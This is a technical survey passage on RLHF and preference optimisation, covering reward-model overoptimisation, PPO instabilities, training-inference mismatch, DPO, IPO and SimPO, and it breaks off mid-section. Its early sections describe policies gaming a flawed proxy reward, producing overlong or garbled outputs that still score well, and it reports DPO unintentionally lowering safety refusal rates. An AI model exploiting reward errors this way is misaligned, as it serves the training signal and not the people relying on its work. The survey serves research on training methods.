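Clean gradients don't help if the reward is wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much damage this does in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6B reward model from InstructGPT instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2B policy against a proxy, using PPO, and checked its responses with the gold model.

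The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the gold score under PPO follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$ and is back to its starting level at $d = e^{\alpha/\gamma}$. That is 2.7 times the distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence, so a run that overshoots the peak slightly loses little. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

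Larger reward models had a smaller $\gamma$ and nearly the same $\alpha$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while making four passes over the same ones did not change it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the amount of data. A 6B policy gained less from training than the 1.2B policy because it started out better, but it peaked at almost the same distance.

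Policies trained with and without the KL penalty had the same gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. The penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance, much as ending the run sooner would, so it did less than its usual justification suggests. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to PPO's settings.

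Fresh labels should help more. If a developer splits the run into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gold score of $\gamma d \log k$, or about $1.4\,\gamma d$ for four stages. This assumes that the constants stay the same at every stage and that distances can be added across stages. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption, but the prediction fits the advantage that Ziegler and colleagues found for fresh labels in summarisation.

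In this synthetic setup, the gold model and the proxies are all GPT-3 models, so they may share errors that people wouldn't make. The gold model also labels with perfect consistency, unlike people, and the experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want. The measured problem is therefore probably milder than the real one.

Huang and colleagues saw the same effect in an ordinary training pipeline. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with four random seeds for each size. Two of the 1B runs drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Those runs had higher rewards than the others, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 rated their summaries above human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

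The reward model was probably the cause. On average, the 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% for the 2.8B models and 77% for the 6.9B models. Training a policy to maximise the 1B models' scores is therefore unlikely to improve its summaries. The same recipe worked with the larger models, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries nearly 80% of the time.

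A bad reward model is hard to spot in advance. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimisation. Zheng and colleagues, however, found that their reward model was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass over the data, yet PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the 200-step version.

Over-optimisation also occurs in offline training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model.

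### Repetitive answers and runaway length

Zheng and colleagues describe a failure they call pattern collapse, in which the policy gives the same kind of answer to everything. With basic PPO, the run appeared to be going well because the training loss converged smoothly and the reward kept rising, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses better.

However, the responses grew longer, the policy moved away from the SFT model, and perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, so a low value for the policy's own responses means that the policy assigns high probability to the tokens it generates. Zheng and colleagues recommend tracking these three quantities instead of the reward and the loss.

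Their reward model may help explain the growing length. They looked at the Chinese test pairs where its scores differed most from human judgments, and in each case it had given the higher score to a noticeably longer response, often one with invented facts. Gao and colleagues describe how such a bias can arise. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model learns that longer is always better, and the policy then produces answers far longer than any in that data. They had seen very long answers in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up.

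A policy can also lose variety even when the reward is accurate. In Xu and colleagues' table, basic PPO solved more CodeContest problems than the SFT model with 10 attempts (4.3% against 0.9%) but fewer with 1,000 (7.7% against 12.0%). The reward came from running the code, so a biased reward model can't explain the shortfall. More likely, the policy had concentrated on a few approaches and stopped producing the unusual ones that sometimes work. Adding only advantage normalisation raised the 1,000-attempt figure above the SFT model's, which suggests that noisy updates had caused much of the loss.

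Zheng and colleagues tried many ways of constraining the policy. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made no difference. Normalising the rewards and clipping them to a narrow range worked for a while, but the warning signs kept growing, so training would probably have collapsed eventually. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 kept long runs stable. A bonus for varied output could also keep them stable, but its effect depended heavily on its settings and how it was implemented.

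### Small details in the code

Some failures that seem inherent to the algorithm are bugs. Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details they had to work out to reproduce OpenAI's summarisation results.

Dropout, a standard way to prevent overfitting, can make PPO unstable. It switches off random parts of a network during training, so the same token gets a slightly different probability each time the model processes it. PPO's probability ratios should all be 1 at the first update, but with dropout they vary at random. The algorithm then reacts to changes that never happened, and the estimate of the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off at every stage.

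Responses can also grow uncontrollably long even when the reward model is unbiased. Developers pad the shorter responses in a batch with a token that the training loss ignores. Many use the end-of-response token as padding, so the loss also ignores the real ending and the model never learns to stop.

The reward model's score is meaningful only at the end-of-sequence token, so a response that reaches the length limit without one has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave every such response a fixed reward of −1, which also trains the policy to finish within the limit.

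### Mismatch between the sampling and training software

Faster sampling has brought the dropout problem back in another form. Most current systems generate responses with a dedicated library such as vLLM and compute gradients with different software. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round at different points, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The policy therefore trains on responses from a slightly different distribution, even when the data is supposed to be exactly on-policy.

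*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the effect of this mismatch alone. It introduces VeXact, a sampling program that reproduces the training software's probabilities bit for bit. With a 1.7B Qwen3 model, the log-probabilities from vLLM and the training software differed little on average, but the largest difference in a typical batch was close to 1, meaning one program assigned a token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

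The main test used a 30B Qwen3 model on maths problems, with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch and has no clipping. The vLLM and VeXact runs differed only in their sampling software. The vLLM run improved until about step 280, after which its training reward dropped from 0.574 to 0.255 and its reward on competition problems kept for validation dropped from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534.

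GRPO, which drops PPO's critic but keeps its clipping, was no more stable. With VeXact, the 1.7B model's training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, when the training software recomputed the old probabilities in PPO's ratio, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to nearly zero. When the system used vLLM's own probabilities instead, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.

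The recomputed version is particularly hard to diagnose. The ratio starts at exactly 1, as it should, but both of its probabilities come from the training software, so it doesn't measure the difference from the program that generated the text. Estimates of the KL divergence between the old and new policies stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Using vLLM's probabilities fixes the ratio, but the update still optimises the policy as the training software computes it. In a small check on school maths problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update, compared with none when VeXact was used.

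The problem is more severe in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a tiny numerical difference can change which parts the model uses, which affects the output much more than rounding alone would. The 30B Qwen3 model is a mixture-of-experts model.

VeXact prevents the mismatch, but its fixed order of calculation makes it somewhat slower. Other methods correct for the mismatch afterwards, usually by weighting each token by the ratio of its two probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* notes that this leaves the text before the token uncorrected. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for physics-olympiad problems, instead multiplies the ratios over the whole response and masks some responses. Such products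 grow quickly. A consistent difference of 0.1% per token becomes a factor of 2.7 over 1,000 tokens.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues instead that the numerical mismatch changes during training and is partly an optimisation problem, and it proposes halving the learning rate at regular intervals. Most of this work concerns maths and science problems with checkable answers. The mismatch would also occur in training on human preferences, but it is unclear how often it ruins those shorter runs.

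### How much the known recipes fix

Defenders of PPO can argue that better practice solves these problems, and they have good evidence for this in the case of noisy gradients and coding faults. Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate for every stage and model size, without tuning it, and their larger models still improved consistently. Zheng and colleagues combined the steps that worked into a recipe called PPO-max, which normalises and clips the rewards, adds the KL penalty, trains the critic first, and mixes in some ordinary text prediction. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps, and human judges preferred the English model's answers to the SFT model's by 62% to 5% on harmlessness and 44% to 30% on helpfulness.

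The recipes conflict, though. Zheng and colleagues found the KL penalty critical at 0.05, but they note that Anthropic had used 0.001 and seen no significant effect. Xu and colleagues got their best results by letting the reference model move, which gradually loosens the penalty. Loosening it is fairly safe when a program checks the answers, but with a learned reward model it removes a limit on how far the policy can drift. Gao and colleagues' curve suggests the policy could then pass the peak. A developer with a new task or a new reward model would still have to experiment.

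None of these recipes corrects the reward model's errors. They can slow the policy's drift or end the run in time, but the developer has to judge when to stop and can't do so from the reward. Zheng and colleagues concede that they aimed for stability more than for better final performance, and that they had no reliable indicator of quality during training. Switching to an offline method would remove the critic, the noise from sampling and the mismatch between programs, but developers would still need to check the answers with something other than the training objective.

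## How DPO replaces reinforcement learning with a classification loss

DPO fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. RLHF's KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy. A developer can minimise the resulting loss like that of any classifier. Most objections to DPO arise because this loss only compares the two responses in a pair.

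### From the objective to the loss

For one prompt $x$, the RLHF objective is a sum over all possible responses:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

The reward $r$ equals $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, so the two terms in the bracket combine into $\beta \log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta} / \pi\big)$. The products $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ don't add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their sum, $Z(x)$, gives a probability distribution:

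$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof.

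Nobody can compute the sum $Z(x)$, called the partition function, so the formula for $\pi^*$ is hard to use directly. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The rewards of two responses to the same prompt contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula:

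$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big).$$

DPO replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts its parameters to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. This is how developers fit a reward model, and the loss has the same form:

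$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. The policy acts as a classifier that predicts which of two responses the labeller chose. Its prediction depends on how much it has raised or lowered each response's probability relative to the reference model.

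Writing the reward this way doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can represent. Rafailov and colleagues group reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt, since these have the same optimal policy. They prove that, under mild assumptions, every such group includes a reward of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

### What one update does

For a single pair, the gradient of the loss is

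$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

Gradient descent steps against this gradient, so the first term in the bracket raises the chosen response's log-probability and the second lowers the rejected response's. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ weights each pair by the probability, under the implicit reward, that the labeller preferred the rejected response $y_l$. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly therefore get the largest weights. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a weight of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693.

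Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight can make the model degenerate. This is probably because log-probabilities have no lower limit, so unweighted updates can keep lowering the probability of a rejected response long after the policy ranks the pair correctly.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and a pair has these values:

| Response | Log-probability under the policy | Log-probability under the reference model | Difference | Implicit reward |
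|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −42 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | −45 | −44 | −1 | −0.1 |

The scaled margin, which is the difference between the implicit rewards, is 0.3. The classifier gives the labeller's choice a probability of $\sigma(0.3)$, or 57.4%. The loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$ and the weight is $\sigma(-0.3) = 0.426$.

Now suppose the policy's log-probabilities are −44 and −49. The differences from the reference model are −2 and −5, so the implicit rewards are −0.2 and −0.5, and the margin is still 0.3. In the first case, the chosen response was 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model. Now it is 7.4 times less likely, and the rejected response is about 148 times less likely. DPO's loss and weight are the same in both cases, because adding the same amount to both log-probabilities leaves the margin unchanged.

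The gradient appears to push the chosen response up, so it may seem odd that its probability can fall. The reason is that both responses depend on the same parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step along $g_w - g_l$ changes them in proportion to

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \propto \langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2.$$

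If $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and their inner product is 5, the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 1 unit and that of the rejected response falls by 4. The gap grows by 3, so the loss falls. This happens when the two responses are so similar that lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other.

### Likelihood displacement

When both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must become more likely, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, which they define as training that reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

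Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or tokens, or the initial supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues showed that it doesn't require many examples or long responses. They asked a model whether it agreed with a statement, with answers one token long. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of answers. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

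| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
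| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The size of the drop in probability is a poor measure of the harm. Llama's probability of answering "Yes" fell almost to zero, but most of it moved to the same word with different capitalisation or a leading space. The meaning reversed only when the two answers in the pair were similar. Models that skipped the supervised stage behaved similarly.

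The last layer of the network helps explain the reversals. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its hidden state with that token's vector. DPO pushes the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The score rises for any token whose vector points in that direction, even if the token appears nowhere in the training data.

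Suppose the vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−1.5, 0) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.5, 1). A step in that direction raises the score of "No" by 0.5 and lowers that of "Never" by 0.75, as intended, but raises that of "Yes" by 1.5. "No" and "Never" both mean disagreement, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, then

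$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

A high score predicts that the chosen response will lose probability. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden state freely, which isn't true of a real network, so the researchers tested the score on real data. They ran DPO separately on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a cause, did not predict displacement. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one.

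Razin and colleagues trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests, but displacement made the models refuse much less often. They sampled two responses per prompt from each model and labelled refusals as better. The models already refused often, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts. Helpfulness was not part of the training goal, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

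The pairs in this experiment were on-policy, so training on the model's own responses doesn't prevent displacement. It may even make it worse, because two samples from one model tend to be similar. Training on pairs from a varied set of other models caused no displacement. Keeping only the 5% of on-policy pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores also worked, and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs preserved the benefit, but keeping more lowered refusal rates again. Discarding at least 85% of the data is a major drawback, though many of the discarded pairs contained little information about what to refuse.

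This experiment is close to a worst case. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign there. It can even be useful, as an example in *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows. A policy scores three responses from their features, which are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose labellers compare only the second and third responses, and prefer the second. DPO pushes the weights along the difference between the two, (½, −½), which raises the first response's score, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's. The second response therefore loses probability to the first, which no labeller has seen. If quality follows the same features, the first response is the best of the three.

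As in the "No" and "Never" case, DPO extrapolates from the difference between two responses, and the loss doesn't show whether the extrapolation makes responses better or worse.

### Whether DPO and RLHF reach the same policy

Rafailov and colleagues claim that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that if a reward function minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, the optimal RLHF policy for that reward also minimises the DPO loss, even if the labellers' preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The proof uses the fact that a reward's Bradley-Terry loss equals the DPO loss of its optimal policy. If another policy had a lower DPO loss, its corresponding reward would have a lower Bradley-Terry loss than the minimum, which is impossible.

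This shows that the best RLHF policy is among DPO's minimisers. It does not show that DPO has no others. Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses and a data set containing one pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$. The loss reaches its minimum when $b = 0$, no matter how the policy divides the remaining probability between $y_1$ and $y_3$. A policy that gives 90% of its probability to a response absent from the data can therefore minimize the loss. PPO can't produce this policy because the RLHF optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, so a response with a reference probability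 of zero stays at zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that PPO's possible solutions are a proper subset of DPO's.

This strict separation requires $y_3$ to have a reference probability of exactly zero. In practice no response does, because a language model gives every token some positive probability. Suppose the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of one in a million instead. With $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF also ends up with nine times as much probability on $y_3$ as on $y_1$ if its reward model scores $y_3$ 1.53 points higher than $y_1$. The data contains no comparison with $y_3$, so the reward model's loss does not prevent such a score.

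There is a practical difference, though it is smaller than the theorem suggests. RLHF goes wrong here only if the reward model overrates $y_3$. As PPO makes $y_3$ more likely, it samples $y_3$ more often and the KL penalty applies to each sample, whereas DPO's loss has no term for $y_3$.

DPO's loss can have more than one optimal policy even when the reference model gives every response some probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe a case with a uniform reference over three responses and data that compares only two of them. The loss determines the ratio between the probabilities of those two but leaves the third probability free. If the best ratio is 3 to 1, (0.75, 0.25, 0), (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) all fit equally well. They worked this out for a different loss, but DPO's depends on the same ratio. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance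 Sampling* (2023) makes the more general point that these losses keep the ratio between two responses' probabilities close to the reference model's ratio, which doesn't keep either probability close to its reference value. Liu and colleagues describe the KL constraint in DPO as implicit, and it can fail to constrain the policy when the data doesn't cover some responses.

In practice, the solution DPO finds depends on where training starts and how the network generalises. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight responses, using data that covered only some of the pairs. In one case, DPO gave an uncovered response a probability of 0.23, up from 0.11 under the reference model. The problem can therefore occur even when the reference model gives a response substantial probability. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO, with its explicit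 KL penalty, still learned the best policy. This is a single toy example, however, so it provides little evidence of how often a large language model would drift this way.

### Near-certain preferences

The proof of equivalence also assumes that a best-fitting reward exists, and in ordinary data it may not. If every labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the Bradley-Terry model's fit keeps improving as the gap between their rewards grows, so no finite gap is best. As the gap grows, the optimal policy's probability for $y_2$ goes to zero for any value of $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences become more certain.

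Small samples make preferences look more certain than they are. Suppose 80% of people prefer $y_1$. If three people vote, there is a 51% chance that all three choose it. With one label per pair, as in much preference data, the observed preference is always unanimous. The weight DPO gives a pair shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so widening the margin always lowers the loss.

In principle, RLHF can have the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the data and gives finite scores, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection, although developers can partly replace it by stopping training early.

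Their alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability of winning a comparison instead of a reward that can grow without limit. For each pair, its loss is

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

IPO's loss is the squared difference between the gap and a target, which is 5 at $\beta = 0.1$. The worked pair has a gap of 3, so its loss is 4 and the update widens the gap. A gap of 7 would also have a loss of 4, but the update would narrow it.

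If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and one is always preferred, DPO's optimum gives the preferred response a probability of 100% at every value of $\beta$. IPO gives it 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$, 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 51% at $\beta = 10$, so $\beta$ again controls how far the policy moves from the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small policies on three consistently ranked responses. DPO always converged on the top-ranked response, while IPO stayed close to the reference when the penalty was strong.

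These experiments used policies with a separate adjustable score for each response. A language model shares its parameters across all prompts, so it can't widen every gap independently, and the toy results probably overstate how quickly DPO overfits. IPO's loss depends on the same gap as DPO's, so it is the same for log-probabilities of −40 and −45 as for −44 and −49. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution only when the data covers the same responses as the reference model and the policy.

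### How much of the response space the data covers

Song and colleagues object that Xu and colleagues' three-response example allows DPO's implicit reward to be arbitrarily wrong and assumes a preference so certain that the true reward would have to be infinite. They then show that DPO can fail even when true rewards are finite and the implicit reward is nearly correct on average for responses drawn from the reference model.

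The reference model again gives nonzero probability only to $y_1$ and $y_2$. Suppose the implicit reward is too low by 0.01 for both, and $\beta = 0.1$. Each response's probability is then $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of its optimal value. The remaining 9.5% goes to $y_3$, which makes the KL divergence infinite and the policy's score on the RLHF objective minus infinity.

This fixes the identified weaknesses, but the KL penalty is still infinite only if the reference probability is zero. If the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of one in a million, the penalty for the 9.5% of probability misplaced on $y_3$ is about 0.11 points. The harm then depends mainly on how bad $y_3$ is, and the data contains no information about that.

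To state the general result, Song and colleagues define two kinds of coverage. Global coverage means that, for every possible policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}.$$

Local coverage requires such a bound, with a constant $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. DPO provably needs global coverage for any guarantee. With global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most proportional to $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the reward on responses from the reference model. For RLHF, local coverage is enough, and the bound is proportional to $C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The local constant is never larger than the global one, so for the same reward error RLHF's guarantee is at least as good as DPO's.

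RLHF has this advantage only if its reward model's scores are bounded. An unbounded score for $y_3$ would make RLHF fail in the same way. Song and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because developers usually clip or normalise rewards. If no score exceeds $R$ in absolute value, the best RLHF policy has a KL divergence of at most $2R/\beta$ from the reference model. DPO's implicit reward has no built-in limit because it is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities.

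The bounds give little indication of how large the difference is in practice. Global coverage must hold even for a policy that always gives the same response, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least 1 divided by that response's reference probability. For the chosen response in the worked pair, this minimum is $e^{42}$, or about $10^{18}$. The local constant can also be very large, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 20, and a policy within it can make a single response about $10^{17}$ times more likely than the reference policy does. The theorem also assumes that RLHF finds the best policy for its reward model, which PPO often fails to do.

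Their experiments are more informative. Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) trains on a fixed set of pairs with DPO's loss, but also samples responses from the current policy and applies the KL penalty to them. These samples need no labels and no reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, with three random seeds per setting, the results were:

| Model | Method | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from the reference model |
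|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO, which controls the policy on its own samples, reduced the drift and improved the summaries, as the theory predicts. It still had a lower win rate than PPO had achieved in earlier work with a similar set-up. It also has to generate samples during training, so it saves less time than DPO.

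### When the reference model prefers the rejected response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO's derivation contains a hidden assumption. For every pair in the data where people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, the optimal RLHF policy must satisfy

$$\pi^*(y_w \mid x) > \pi^*(y_l \mid x).$$

RLHF doesn't guarantee this, because the KL penalty can hold the policy to a reference model that strongly favours the rejected response. Write $\delta_\pi = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$ for a policy's preference between the two, and $\Delta r$ for the difference between their true rewards. The formula for the optimal policy gives $\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \Delta r/\beta$, so the assumption holds when

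$$\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} > -\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model's log-probabilities are −50 for the chosen response and −35 for the rejected one, so $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = -15$. If $\Delta r = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, then $\delta_{\pi^*} = -5$, and the best RLHF policy still makes the rejected response about 148 times as likely as the chosen one.

Yang and colleagues show that DPO can reduce its loss in such cases without correcting the ranking. Any policy with $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} < \delta_\pi < 0$ has a lower loss than the reference model but still favours the rejected response. They also claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the assumption holds for every pair.

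The "only if" seems too strong. In the example, the best RLHF policy has a scaled DPO margin of $0.1 \times (-5 + 15) = 1$, which is exactly the true difference in reward. So with enough labels to show how often people prefer each response, the same policy minimizes DPO's loss. The derivation requires the policy to have raised the chosen response by the right amount relative to the reference model, but the chosen response doesn't have to be the more probable one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proof also has no condition on how the reference model ranks the pair. Yang and colleagues concede that RLHF's optimum can favour the rejected response, and they call this the correct trade-off between reward and KL penalty.

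The two methods do differ when each pair has a single label, because DPO then has no finite margin to stop at and keeps pushing towards the right ranking. Yang and colleagues warn that the gradient may become too weak to reach it. The gradient's weight starts at 0.5 however badly the reference model ranks the pair. In the example, it is still 0.18 when the two responses become equally likely, so training slows but doesn't stop. If $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ were −50, the weight would fall to 0.007 by that point, and a normal run might never correct the ranking.

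Constrained preference optimisation subtracts an extra margin inside DPO's loss, so the policy must widen the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses further to reach the same loss. Its reported benchmark scores are higher than DPO's.

The assumption can be violated because the chosen response is longer, even if the model hasn't learned the wrong preference. Each extra token lowers a response's total log-probability, so long responses almost always have lower totals. At an average of −0.5 per token, a chosen response of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −50, and a rejected one of 40 tokens has −20. The reference model then gives the rejected response a probability $e^{30}$ times higher, even though the average log-probability per token is the same for both.

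## How SimPO removes the reference model

Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens removes this effect of length, so both responses in the example score −0.5. SimPO uses this average as its implicit reward and therefore needs no reference model. It also adds a target margin, a fixed amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's.

### The loss and its gradient

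Meng and colleagues define the reward of a response with $|y|$ tokens as

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \beta \cdot \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}.$$

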